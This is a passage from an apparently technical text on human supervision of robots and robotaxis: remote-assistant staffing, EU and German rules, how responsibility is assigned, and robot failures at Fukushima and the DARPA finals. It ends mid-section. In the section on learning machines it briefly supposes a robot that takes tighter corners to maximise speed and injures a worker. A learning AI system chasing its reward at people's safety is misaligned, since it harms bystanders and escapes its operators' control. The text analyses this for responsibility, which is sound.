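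Robotaxi companies have largely stopped having a person watch each car. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty on 17 February for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars for each assistant. The assistants don't continuously monitor the cars. When a car's software can't resolve a situation, it sends a question to an available assistant, who may answer within seconds and then become available again.

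An assistant who divided an hour equally among 43 cars, with no gaps, could give each at most 1.4 minutes, though not every car is on the road at once. The ratio may have changed since then. Herger (2026) reports in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that Waymo was operating in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September, up from six cities in February.

Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the trucking company Aurora lets its assistants give only information or advice. If nobody answers, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's cars typically stop or slow to a crawl and ask an assistant to approve a plan or suggest another.

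According to its letter, Tesla lets its remote assistants drive a car as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February it had used the tool only in training.

With this arrangement, nobody has to watch through long, quiet periods, but the car has to detect when it needs help. Uber's software determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote assistant would have received the request too late. Waymo acknowledges that it does not design these requests to prevent collisions, which the car must avoid on its own.

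An assistant can also give the wrong answer. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted an assistant in Michigan to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, so the scene may have been misleading. But The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its cars in December, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes.

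The companies all told Markey that their cars would reject dangerous advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this. The doubt seems justified, because a car that needs a person to identify a signal may have no better information for rejecting a wrong answer. The report also criticises Waymo for employing about half of its assistants in the Philippines, where the connection has a longer delay. That delay can't explain the Austin error, because the assistant was in the United States.

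All seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene, so outsiders can't tell how heavily the cars depend on people. Cruise, which has since closed its robotaxi service, had 1.5 workers per car, who intervened every 2 to 5 kilometres, according to a *New York Times* investigation cited by Guillaud (2026) in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*.

### What regulators ask for

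As of March 2026, the United States had no federal standards for remote assistance. Senator Markey has called for federal oversight, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Guillaud reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, urged Congress to regulate robotaxis after they blocked traffic again on 4 July, when fireworks and traffic jams disrupted the cars and drained many of their batteries.

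States have acted sooner. Texas will require licensing and emergency response plans after robotaxis blocked first responders, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). Since July 2026, California has required companies to keep a phone line open for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link to a remote person. If officials close off an area, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it.

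These rules require someone to be free to take calls from outsiders, a separate duty from responding to requests from the cars. Remote assistants already do some of this work. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, causing minor injuries, the car braked automatically. An assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

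A plant can adopt the same idea at little cost by printing a phone number on its inspection robot. A firefighter who finds the robot blocking a stairwell can then call someone who can move it. If only the operator can answer, the call will come when she is busiest.

### Staffing a run

The people running the inspection robot's site now have to decide who watches, for how long and with what help. Experiments support some of the usual measures, while others are customs that seem sensible.

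| Measure | For the inspection robot | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An attendant with no other duty | One person in the corridor watches and carries a stop button | Tested in a flight simulator |
| Short watches | Two attendants change places every half-hour | Tested in the laboratory with faint signals |
| The robot stops before it calls for help | The operator receives the call when the robot is already still | Follows from takeover times, but not tested directly |
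| A second watcher | The operator watches by camera as well | Custom, which the NTSB supports |
| A hand on the stop button | The attendant holds the button whenever a program is new | Custom |
| A camera that detects looking away | A chime sounds at the operator's desk | In use, but its effect here is unmeasured |
| Rehearsed stops | Everyone practises on the real robot | Bainbridge recommends practice, but cites no trial of stop drills |

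Robot manufacturers and laboratories reached similar rules about attendants through practice. Hyundai Robotics' *Safety Measures When Operting the Robot* requires two people for teaching an industrial robot, one of them ready to press the emergency stop at any time. The person overseeing the work must be able to see the whole robot and must have no other job. A robotics laboratory at the University of Illinois requires a "safety-buddy" whenever a robot moves autonomously. Whoever runs new code must keep a hand on the emergency stop, and nobody nearby may wear headphones.

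For the inspection robot, "no other duty" should mean that the attendant doesn't take notes, answer the radio or keep visitors away. If people in the corridor need to be redirected, someone else should do it. The attendant should stand clear of the robot's path, with a view of both the robot and the doorways ahead of it. The robot stops if the attendant has to leave.

A second watcher helps less than expected because two people can fail together, like the two channels of an emergency stop circuit. If each relaxes because the other is there, both may miss a hazard that either would have caught alone. Giving them different areas to watch reduces this reliance but also removes the second check, so both should watch the most dangerous doorway.

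#### How long a watch should last

Companies' shift rules vary widely, and none comes with evidence of its effect on attention. In the letters to Markey, Aurora describes 12-hour shifts with breaks away from the desk. May Mobility gives its assistants 10 minutes off for every 75 worked and keeps their phones out of reach. Tesla's assistants typically do 7.5 hours of active work, with two 15-minute breaks and lunch.

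These schedules are for people who answer questions, which keeps them busier than a stop attendant in an empty corridor. Mackworth's half-hour is a better starting point for the length of an attendant's turn, so a three-hour inspection would take two attendants and six turns. If the plant can't spare two people, it can run the robot when the corridor is closed, or make the robot slow and gentle enough not to need an attendant.

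#### Alarms worth answering

Alarms should come early enough for the operator to act on them, and be rare enough that she still believes them. If the scanner raises two false alarms an hour and a real hazard occurs once in 100 hours, she will hear 200 false alarms for each real one. This ratio is less dangerous if the robot can stop by itself, because the person in front of it is already safer by the time the operator decides whether to believe the alarm.

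Bainbridge warns that many flashing red lights will confuse an operator, and that automatic control can hide a slow failure. If one of the inspection robot's tracks starts to slip, its computer may correct the steering so well that the picture looks normal until the track fails on the stairs. The robot should therefore raise an alarm when its corrections become unusually large, even if it is still on course. The alarm also needs testing at the start of each shift, because the operator is unlikely to notice if it has stopped working.

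#### Practising the stop

Bainbridge suggests having operators control a process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator instead. The inspection robot's operator could steer it through the first corridor every morning before handing over to the automation. She would keep some of her skill and learn how the robot is behaving that day.

The attendants and the operator should also practise stopping the robot at moments they don't expect. Someone could slide a foam dummy out of a doorway, far enough ahead for the robot to stop, and record how long each person takes to press the button. The robot's scanner stays on, but the test measures only the person's response. Bainbridge advises against making the automation fail more often for practice, because operators would stop trusting it.

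A few successful drills are weak evidence of a low miss rate. If the operator catches all 20 dummies in 20 drills, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Drills near the end of a watch are the most informative because her attention is likely to be weakest then. If she misses a dummy, the site should check the recording before retraining her, since the camera may never have shown it.

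## Deciding who answers for safety

When a robot injures a worker its operator didn't see, people will ask who was responsible. Suppose the inspection robot traps a maintenance worker's ankle against a wall because its scanner, coated in dust, failed to detect him. The operator could have pressed the stop button, but the plant manager had given her two corridors to watch and she was looking at the other one. The integrator, the company that installed the robot and connected it to the plant's network, had never tested the scanner in dust, and the manufacturer's instructions didn't mention dust.

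### Four meanings of "responsible"

"Who was responsible?" can be any of four questions:

- **Duty to act:** Whose job was it to prevent the injury?
- **Legal liability:** Who has to pay compensation or face a penalty?
- **Blame:** Who did something wrong that they could have avoided?
- **Explanation:** Who has to tell the injured man and the inspectors what happened and why?

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in 1968 how easily people can switch between meanings of "responsible". In his story, a sea captain was responsible for his passengers' safety, but he got drunk and was responsible for the loss of the ship.

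For the inspection robot, the answers might look like this, though liability varies between countries:

| | Duty to act | Legal liability | Blame | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Watch her corridor, stop the robot, refuse an unsafe start | Often limited, unless she was seriously negligent | If she could have stopped it and didn't try | What she saw and did |
| Employer | Provide enough trained people, set limits, maintain the robot | Usually the first to face a claim, often through insurance | If it gave her more than anyone could watch | Why the robot was running there, with people nearby |
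| Integrator | Make the robot, buttons and link work together, and test them | For faulty installation | If it skipped a test it knew was necessary | How it chose the timeout and tested the scanner |
| Manufacturer | Design a safe robot and describe its limits | For a defective product, even without fault | If it hid or ignored a known weakness | How the scanner and brakes should have behaved |

In the accident with the dusty scanner, the operator had a duty to watch both corridors but could not have done so, so she deserves little blame. The manager who drew up the roster deserves more. The manufacturer may also be to blame, because dust in a plant corridor is easy to foresee. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary from the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that machinery must be safe both in its intended use and under conditions that people can reasonably foresee.

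An employer keeps its own safety duty even when a permit names the operator as responsible. Under the EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work, employers are responsible for their workers' safety in every aspect related to the work, and the workers' own obligations do not reduce this responsibility.

Asking several people who is responsible for the robot is therefore only a crude test. A better test is to ask each of them all four questions, because one person is rarely the right answer to every question.

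### What the EU's supervisor may do

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Webinar*, an autumn 2026 announcement from the Swedish research institute RISE, gives the same date, so the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it.

The regulation defines a "driver" as an operator responsible for a machine's movement, who may guide it by remote control. It defines a "supervisor" as a person responsible for supervising autonomous mobile machinery. The inspection robot's operator is a driver while she holds the stick, and she may become a supervisor when the robot starts following its own route.

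The person overseeing a robot becomes a supervisor only if the robot qualifies as autonomous. In its autonomous mode, the robot must ensure all the essential safety functions in its area "without permanent interaction of an operator". If it depends on her to notice people in the corridor, it does not meet this definition. A manufacturer therefore can't replace the scanner with a supervisor. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to work in an enclosed, protected zone, detect people and obstacles by itself, or do both if the risks call for it.

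The supervisor works through a "supervisory function", which the regulation defines as "remote non permanent surveillance" by a device that gives her information or alerts and accepts limited orders. Autonomous machines need one only "where relevant". The function may let her only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

That is much less than Sheridan's supervisory control, in which a person also plans the work and teaches the robot. Telling the robot to photograph gauge 7 is not one of the three actions. A designer who wants to put that command on the same screen should agree with the assessor on which part of the rules covers it.

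The condition on remote retreats applies to all three orders. The supervisor must be able to see the robot's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the robot's protective devices must be working. A camera picture counts as indirect sight, but a robot with only a forward-facing camera should refuse an order to back out of a dead end because the supervisor cannot see the area behind it.

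The condition also covers the order to stop. Read literally, it would disable the remote stop when the picture fails and the supervisor can no longer see the robot, which can't be the purpose. The designer can avoid this problem by making the robot stop by itself when the picture fails, and by keeping the remote stop available with or without a picture.

The regulation also bans the machine from operating while the supervisory function is inactive. This is compatible with "non permanent surveillance" because the ban concerns the device rather than the person's attention. The robot must stop working if the link fails, but it may continue while the supervisor reads an email, provided that the link works and the device can still alert her.

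The regulation does not define "active", so it is less clear what happens if the supervisor goes home and leaves the screen on. A cautious manufacturer would require somebody to be logged in and would make the robot stop if nobody acknowledged an alert within, say, 30 seconds. The login would also record who was supervising.

The alerts must cover present or impending dangerous situations that require her to intervene. This is hard to meet because the robot can't alert her to a person its scanner has missed. The regulation partly compensates by requiring the control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when someone gives an order remotely. If she presses "start" while a worker is kneeling in front of the tracks, the robot should stay still.

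The supervisor under the EU regulation is therefore someone the robot can call, and she does not have to watch it constantly. The manufacturer has to make the robot safe while she is not looking. The regulation's penalties apply to "economic operators" (manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors), not to her. Whether she is liable for an accident depends on national law.

### Where the AI Act's oversight rule went

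Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, notice when it goes wrong, avoid trusting it too much, override it and stop it safely.

This rule will not apply directly to machinery. In July 2026, the European Union moved the Machinery Regulation to a different section of the AI Act's list of product laws. The Council of the EU (2026) describes AI systems under that section as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the AI Act. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

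The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for about 18 months before it contains an oversight rule specific to AI. The rules on the supervisory function apply from the start, whether or not the robot uses AI.

The new requirements will cover only high-risk systems. Software that has learned to read gauges would probably not count as high-risk, because a misread gauge does not stop the robot from protecting people, but software that has learned to tell a person from a shadow, and brakes when it detects a person, might. If such software can change its own behaviour, the Machinery Regulation already requires an outside body to take part in the assessment.

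The two approaches may be hard to combine. Suppose the robot stops in front of a plastic curtain because its software has classified the curtain as a person. Article 14 seems to favour letting the operator override the software, but the Machinery Regulation requires the control system to keep performing its safety functions whatever she orders. The Commission will have to decide how far an override may go.

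The list of AI Act articles that the Commission must carry over includes Article 14, which concerns design, but omits Article 26, which requires organisations using high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A plant could therefore own a robot that is well designed for oversight and assign its oversight to somebody who has never used it. Other laws, such as those on workplace safety, would have to prevent that.

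### Germany's remote drivers

German law gives a remote driver heavier duties. The transport ministry's ordinance, *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), lets people drive cars, vans, trucks and buses on public roads from outside the vehicle. It took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial, according to the law firm CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*.

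A remote driver is legally the vehicle's driver for as long as she steers it or is required to steer it, so she remains the driver even if she walks away from the desk in the middle of a turn. According to CMS, she has all of an ordinary driver's duties, including constantly watching the traffic. The company that operates the system counts as the vehicle's keeper and is liable for accidents even if it is not at fault. The driver can be liable too, but under German road traffic law she can avoid liability by showing that she was not at fault.

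In return, the ordinance requires the keeper to give her a reasonable chance of doing the job:

- It must employ her and name her in its application for an operating area. She must be at least 21 and have held the right licence for three years without a break.
- It must train her in subjects such as transmission delay, workload, motion sickness from screens, and taking and handing back control.
- It must have enough qualified drivers. If it uses an unqualified one, the authority must withdraw its permission for the area.
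- She may drive only one vehicle at a time, and the normal limits on driving hours apply.

According to CMS, a remote operator may watch several automated vehicles as long as she drives only one of them. That could bring back the takeover problem each time she switches vehicles.

The ordinance also uses the term *Fahrtverzug*, or "driving lag", for the distance a vehicle covers without the driver's control because of the transmission delay. With 0.25 seconds of video delay and 0.1 seconds for the command, the inspection robot's lag at 1 m/s is 0.35 metres. A truck at 50 km/h with the same delay would travel 4.9 metres.

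The ordinance doesn't apply to a robot in a plant corridor, but it is a useful model because it ties the driver's duties to the keeper's. The Bundesministerium für Verkehr also requires each keeper to commission independent research into how remote driving affects the drivers, and the final report is due 36 months after the vehicle's registration. Until those reports arrive, it will be hard to tell whether the training and hours are adequate.

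### Robots outside the rules

Many of the jobs for which people first wanted telerobots fall outside the main safety rules.

| Telerobot | ISO 10218, for industrial robots | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Arm in a nuclear plant | May not apply to a remotely operated manipulator | Does not apply if compliance could undermine nuclear safety |
| Undersea vehicle | Does not apply | Does not apply to machinery installed on seagoing ships or mobile offshore units |
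| Bomb-disposal robot | Does not apply to military or police robots | Does not apply if the maker designed it specially for military or police use |
| Laboratory prototype | Applies only if it is an industrial robot | Does not apply if the maker designed it specially for research and temporary laboratory use |
| Remotely driven truck | Does not apply | Does not apply, because vehicle law covers it |
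| The inspection robot | Does not address the risks of driving around | Applies |

The EU's exclusions are narrower than they appear. If a police force buys the inspection robot from the manufacturer's ordinary catalogue, the regulation still applies, because nobody designed the robot specially for the police. The same reasoning applies to a university that buys a commercial humanoid for its laboratory. A prototype that students built for a six-month experiment may be exempt, but the exemption would be hard to defend once the prototype was carrying parcels round the building every day.

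Even with an exemption from the regulation, the laboratory, as an employer, must still keep its staff safe. It has to work out for itself the information that a manufacturer's assessment would otherwise provide, such as how far the robot travels before it stops.

### When a change makes the owner a manufacturer

The employer can take on a manufacturer's duties by changing the robot. The European Union calls such a change a "substantial modification" if it passes each of these tests:

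1. Somebody makes it, physically or in software, after the robot has gone on sale or into use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Suppose the plant raises the robot's top speed from 1 to 2 m/s by editing a setting. The braking distance grows from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. With 0.1 seconds for the scanner and motor controller to react, the robot now needs 1 metre to stop instead of 0.3 metres. If the scanner triggers a stop at 1 metre, no margin remains. The plant therefore needs a longer-range scanner and must reprogram the safety controller to use it. If the manufacturer had not planned for this, the change is a substantial modification.

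Mounting a heavy tool on the arm could also qualify if the robot then needed a counterweight to stay upright. Replacing a camera with one of the same size and weight would not qualify, nor would an update the manufacturer had planned.

A person or company that substantially modifies a robot legally becomes the manufacturer of the affected machine. The manufacturer must assess the robot, declare on its sole responsibility that it complies, and keep the evidence. People who modify their own machines for private, non-professional use are exempt. A plant that builds a robot for its own use is a manufacturer from the start. The regulation has no separate category for integrators, but an integrator that joins several machines into a working whole and sells it under its own name can also be a manufacturer.

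The fourth test can miss dangerous changes. If a technician raises the heartbeat timeout from half a second to a minute, the robot becomes much more dangerous. But changing the number back requires no new protective device, so the change may not count as substantial. The employer still has to answer for it under workplace safety law. The German ordinance avoids this problem by requiring the keeper to report every change to the remote-driving system and wait for approval before using the vehicle on public roads again. That is safer, but a plant that had to wait for an authority after every small repair might put off necessary repairs.

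### Should a named human always answer?

In 2010, Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) brought together experts who wrote five principles for robotics. One is that humans, not robots, are responsible agents. Another is that people should always be able to find out who is legally responsible for a robot. The group suggested a register like the one for cars, so that an injured person would have somewhere to start looking for whoever is responsible.

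Robin Murphy and David Woods took a related position in a 2009 article proposing alternatives to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Their first law forbids a human to deploy a robot unless the people and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This makes whoever decides to use the robot responsible before anything goes wrong. Their third law lets a robot protect itself only if it also provides a smooth transfer of control to others. Suddenly giving an operator control of a robot that is already slipping down the stairs would not meet that condition.

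These proposals have a clear advantage over leaving responsibility to "the team", because a named person has a reason to ask questions beforehand and can't later say that somebody else was handling it. They also prevent a company from blaming the robot. The first law is harder to apply to robots that must balance, because designers can't yet look up the highest standard for them.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a danger in naming people as responsible for safety. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, the loss of Air France flight 447 and the Tempe crash, after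 which prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber.

Elish's argument allows that operators sometimes have control and deserve blame. In Tempe, an attentive driver could probably have prevented the death. She can deserve blame for watching her phone even though the company also deserves blame for relying on one person to stay alert for hours. It is a mistake to stop looking for causes after finding the person closest to the accident.

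Another objection is that operators will take less care if they expect to be excused. The threat of blame may stop an operator from looking at a phone, but it can't do much about the ordinary fading of attention on a quiet watch. An incentive would be more useful if it applied to the manager, who can shorten the watches.

The EPSRC principles can be reconciled with Elish's argument because they do not require the responsible person to be the operator. They call for a person whom others can find, and the group accepted that a designer and a user might share liability. The inspection robot should have the plant manager's name painted on its side, because the manager can change the speed, the staffing and the route. The log should record the operator's name so that others know whom to ask about what happened at 10:42.

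### Machines that learn

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines, nobody can fairly answer. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning in use changes its own behaviour, in ways that its manufacturer and operator can't fully predict or control.
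3. It is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible for what it has learned to do.
4. Society is unlikely to give up such machines, so some injuries will have nobody responsible for them.

Suppose the inspection robot learns to finish its rounds faster by taking corners more tightly, and one day it hits a worker behind a door. The programmer never wrote an instruction to turn that tightly, and the operator could not have known that the robot would pass closer to the corner than it had the day before.

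The second step is the weakest in a case like this. Anyone could have predicted that a robot rewarded for speed might drive closer to walls, even if nobody could have predicted that particular corner. A dog's owner can't predict each bite either, yet we blame an owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground. The manufacturer could have fixed a minimum distance that learning can't change, or stopped the learning before delivery. If it did neither, it can answer for that decision.

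This reply works less well when no competent engineer would have expected the behaviour. Then nobody may deserve blame, but the law can still make the manufacturer or the keeper pay, as Germany does with vehicles, because liability without fault doesn't require that anyone could have predicted the harm. Accidents that were nobody's fault happened long before learning machines, though some people will find it unsatisfying that an insurer pays and nobody admits to having done wrong.

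Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that the responsibility gap is four gaps, which concern blame, explaining oneself to those affected, explaining oneself to the public, and the duty to prevent harm. Closing one gap doesn't close the others. Insurance can compensate an injured worker, but nobody can explain why the robot cut the corner unless somebody has kept the old versions of the software and a record of what the robot learned and when. The duty to prevent harm is the easiest to assign, because the employer can give it to somebody before the robot first moves.

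### Conditions for holding the operator responsible

It is fair to blame an operator for failing to stop the robot only if she had the information, time, authority and training to stop it, and could have done so without being punished.

**Information.** She must have been able to see the danger or receive an alert about it. Investigators should check what her screen displayed at the time rather than what the camera could show, because a frozen picture would have given her no reason to act.

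**Time.** Rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the time she had to notice and press the button:

*t* = (*D* − *b*) / *v* − *t*₂

where *D* is the distance to the person when they appeared, *b* the braking distance, *v* the speed and *t*₂ the delay in the equipment. In the earlier example of a worker who steps out one metre ahead, she has only 0.5 seconds at 1 m/s, which few people could manage, but 1.6 seconds at half the speed. Whoever set the speed limit therefore decided whether she had a chance, and should answer for the result if she did not.

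The person who answers for safety must have the authority to stop the robot without asking anyone, and to refuse to start it. If a production manager can overrule her refusal, the manager should have to do so in writing and take over responsibility for that run. She also needs authority over the hazards she can see. An operator who has reported a dusty scanner three times, but can't take the robot out of service, has met her responsibility.

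The German list is a good starting point for training, especially its items on transmission delay and taking over control. For the inspection robot, she should also have practised the stop on the real machine, both on stairs and on level ground. A signed attendance sheet is weak evidence that she can do it.

**Freedom to stop.** She must not lose pay or her job for stopping the robot. The 1989 framework directive protects workers who act to avoid serious and imminent danger when they can't reach their superior, unless they were careless or negligent. It may not cover a stop that turns out to be unnecessary, so the employer should promise in its own rules not to punish her for one.

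Pay can discourage stopping too. A German law on professional drivers, published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, bans paying them by distance or the amount of goods they carry, unless the payment can't affect road safety. A plant that pays its operator a bonus for each gauge photographed gives her a similar reason to keep the robot moving. If the log shows no unnecessary stops in a year, the manager should find out whether the robot is that good or people are afraid to press the button.

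A missing condition excuses an operator only for the failures it helped to cause. An operator who never learned how to release the joint brakes is not to blame for freeing a trapped worker slowly, but not knowing this doesn't excuse her if the robot hit him while she was watching television. Before the first run, the employer should go through the five conditions with the operator where she will work. If she can't confirm all five, the robot should stay parked until someone with the authority to fix the problem has fixed it.

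## Using robots in situations nobody prepared for

Suppose a pipe bursts in the plant's cellar, and the manager wants the inspection robot to find the leak. Sending the robot is better than sending a person, because the water may have reached an electrical cabinet, but nobody has ever driven the robot in the cellar.

This is improvised use, meaning use of a robot for a task, place or program that nobody had in mind when designing its safety arrangement. In the cellar, four things that people normally rely on may no longer hold:

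- **The risk assessment** covers maintenance workers in a lit corridor, not electricians wading in the dark.
- **The safe state** in the corridor is to stand still. In rising water, standing still may flood the battery, and on the cellar stairs it may block the only way out.
- **The operator's practice** was all in the corridor, so she doesn't know how deep water or a missing step looks on her screen.
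- **The link** may not reach through the cellar's concrete ceiling.

An emergency can justify going ahead anyway, but the manager should know which of the four have failed. A new program in a familiar room may affect only the risk assessment, while a borrowed robot in a wrecked building can affect all four. Real cases show who was watching, who could stop the robot, whether stopping was safe, and what people changed afterwards.

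### Quince at Fukushima

After the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Radiation kept people from working inside the reactor buildings for long. Japan's government had paid to develop nuclear emergency robots after an accident at Tokaimura in 1999, but the work had ended without any of them entering service. The plant's owner, TEPCO, therefore had to borrow robots. The first to enter the reactor buildings, in April, were PackBots, which the American company iRobot had designed for soldiers. TEPCO sent in two together so that one could film the other opening a door.

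Quince was a tracked robot of about 27 kg that Japanese researchers had built to search disaster sites. Keiji Nagatani and colleagues, who adapted it for the Fukushima plant, described the preparations in 2013. They exposed its commercial electronics to gamma rays and found that the parts lasted more than 100 hours at the dose rate they expected. They couldn't test the radio in the damaged buildings, so they tried it at Hamaoka, a similar nuclear plant. They concluded that it would be unreliable and added a communication cable. Meanwhile, the TEPCO staff who would operate the robot practised in a laboratory. Quince reached Fukushima on 20 June 2011, more than three months after the accident.

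On its first mission, Quince was supposed to install a water gauge in the basement of a reactor building, but a stair landing was narrower than expected and the robot had to turn back. On later missions, it climbed to upper floors to measure radiation and take pictures. On 20 October, while Quince was returning from the fifth floor of the Unit 2 building, its cable failed and left it stranded on the third floor.

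A cable is a difficult link to manage on stairs because friction multiplies at every corner. If a robot drags a cable behind it, the pull it needs is

*T* = *T*₀ *e*^(*μφ*)

where *T*₀ is the drag at the far end, *μ* is the friction coefficient and *φ* is the total angle through which the cable bends, in radians. With a coefficient of 0.3, each right-angled corner multiplies the pull by 1.6. After ten corners, a drag of 1 newton has become about 111 newtons, close to the most that a 27 kg robot could pull on a smooth floor. A robot that carries its own reel can lay the cable down without dragging it, but it then has to wind it up or avoid it on the way back.

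Quince's operators watched through its cameras and could stop it whenever the cable worked. Stopping put nobody in danger, because nobody was nearby. But once the cable failed, they couldn't make the robot move again, and anyone who went to fetch it would have received a dose of radiation. Stopping after losing the link is usually safe in a plant corridor, where somebody can walk over and restart the robot. If nobody can reach the robot, it may be better for it to retrace its route until the link returns, provided it can get down the stairs using its own sensors.

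In early 2012, the researchers supplied two replacement robots with better cable handling. If one robot's cable failed, the other could relay its signals by radio.

### A stopped robot in the way

A stranded robot can also block people and other robots. Suppose the inspection robot is 60 cm wide and the cellar stairs are 90 cm wide. If the robot stops halfway down, it leaves a 30 cm gap, which is too narrow for a firefighter with breathing apparatus. A second robot of the same size couldn't get past either.

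*Deploying the NASA Valkyrie Humanoid for IED Response* (2019) describes tests of a humanoid robot, built by NASA for space, on bomb-disposal tasks. Of 33 timed runs, 19 succeeded, 10 ended in falls, and four ended with the robot in a walking posture from which it couldn't recover. The robot's walk could be paused, mainly to prevent falls when a foot had not landed properly. But a robot that has paused safely beside a doorway may still be blocking it, and near a real bomb somebody would have to decide whether to go in and move the robot.

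The clean-up of Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant where a reactor partly melted in 1979, benefited from preparation. Engineers from Carnegie Mellon University had time to build a remote vehicle for its basement. In 1984, more than five years after the accident, the crew lowered the vehicle in by crane, so they knew beforehand how they could get it out. Quince's team, by contrast, had three months to prepare and couldn't measure the stairs in the building.

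For the cellar, the simplest equivalent of the crane is a strong rope tied to the robot's frame. On the 35-degree stairs, gravity pulls the 60 kg robot downhill with about 340 newtons. If its tracks have locked and slide with a friction coefficient of 0.6, dragging it up takes another 290 newtons. The total of 630 newtons is a hard pull for two people, so the manager should find a third person or a winch first. Somebody also has to keep the rope out of the tracks.

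### The DARPA finals

The US military research agency DARPA started its Robotics Challenge in response to Fukushima (Darvish, Penco and colleagues, *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots*, 2023). At the finals in June 2015, each robot had an hour to drive a car, get out, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble or debris, and climb stairs. The operators were out of sight of the robots, and DARPA deliberately degraded the link between them for much of the run.

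Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* reports that 23 teams competed, 19 scored and 10 won more than half the points. Three completed all eight tasks, according to The Robot Report.

The teams had prepared for the finals for years, so the finals involved less improvisation than Fukushima. But DARPA controlled the course, and small differences from the teams' practice sites caused trouble. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues compiled the teams' own explanations in *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*. The eventual winner, KAIST from South Korea, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Another team's software misjudged the ground level by 4 cm, and its robot fell.

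The table shows what happened to some of the leading teams and two others.

| Team | What went wrong | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| WPI-CMU | One of the robot's arms failed while it was holding a drill | The robot froze, and the operator recovered it |
| IHMC | Operator errors and a software bug on the first day | The robot fell twice |
| MIT | Operator errors on the first day | A fall that day broke a forearm, so the robot skipped the drilling task |
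| Tartan Rescue | The link failed while the robot was driving on the second day | It crashed the car |
| NimbRo Rescue | The robot got caught in debris on its second run | It never attempted the stairs |
| AIST-NEDO | The software misjudged the ground level | The robot fell as it left the rough ground |

Atkeson and colleagues report that each of the top six teams made a major operator error, which led to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a "reset", in which people stepped in to help the robot. This is their clearest count, as they don't give totals for operator errors, falls or rescues across all the teams. The reports were voluntary, and the people who analysed them had competed themselves, so less flattering incidents may be missing. Separately, *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (Norton, Ober and colleagues, 2017) counted critical incidents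 and compared them with how the teams controlled their robots. It found that teams tended to do better when they balanced the operator's abilities with the robot's.

#### Slow robots and hurried people

The WPI-CMU team, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon, decided to go slowly. Its Boston Dynamics Atlas humanoid took one 40 cm step every four seconds, although it could reliably walk four times as fast. It finished its first run with about 30 seconds to spare. Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report in *No Falls, No Resets* that it scored 14 of 16 points over two days. It was the only robot that attempted every task without falling or needing a person to touch it.

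The time limit caused problems by making the operators hurry. The team looked for evidence that the other robots fell because they moved too fast, and found none. IHMC reported that its robot walked faster and fell less often when a fall would not end the run, because its operators became less anxious. A slower robot helps if its operator uses the extra time to look, and removing the deadline can give her that time.

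Teams also had limited practice. DARPA did not allow safety lines to catch falling robots during the rehearsal, so IHMC and WPI-CMU skipped most of the tasks for fear of wrecking their robots. NimbRo Rescue, from the University of Bonn, began regular practice of nearly complete runs only about two weeks before the finals, according to *NimbRo Rescue* (2018). Its operators had also specialised in different tasks, so the team could have been severely weakened if one of them had fallen ill. The team still completed seven tasks in 34 minutes, faster than any other team with seven points.

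#### A stop that kept the robot standing

The WPI-CMU robot could stop itself before it fell. Its software estimated a point on the floor that shows where the robot is about to tip:

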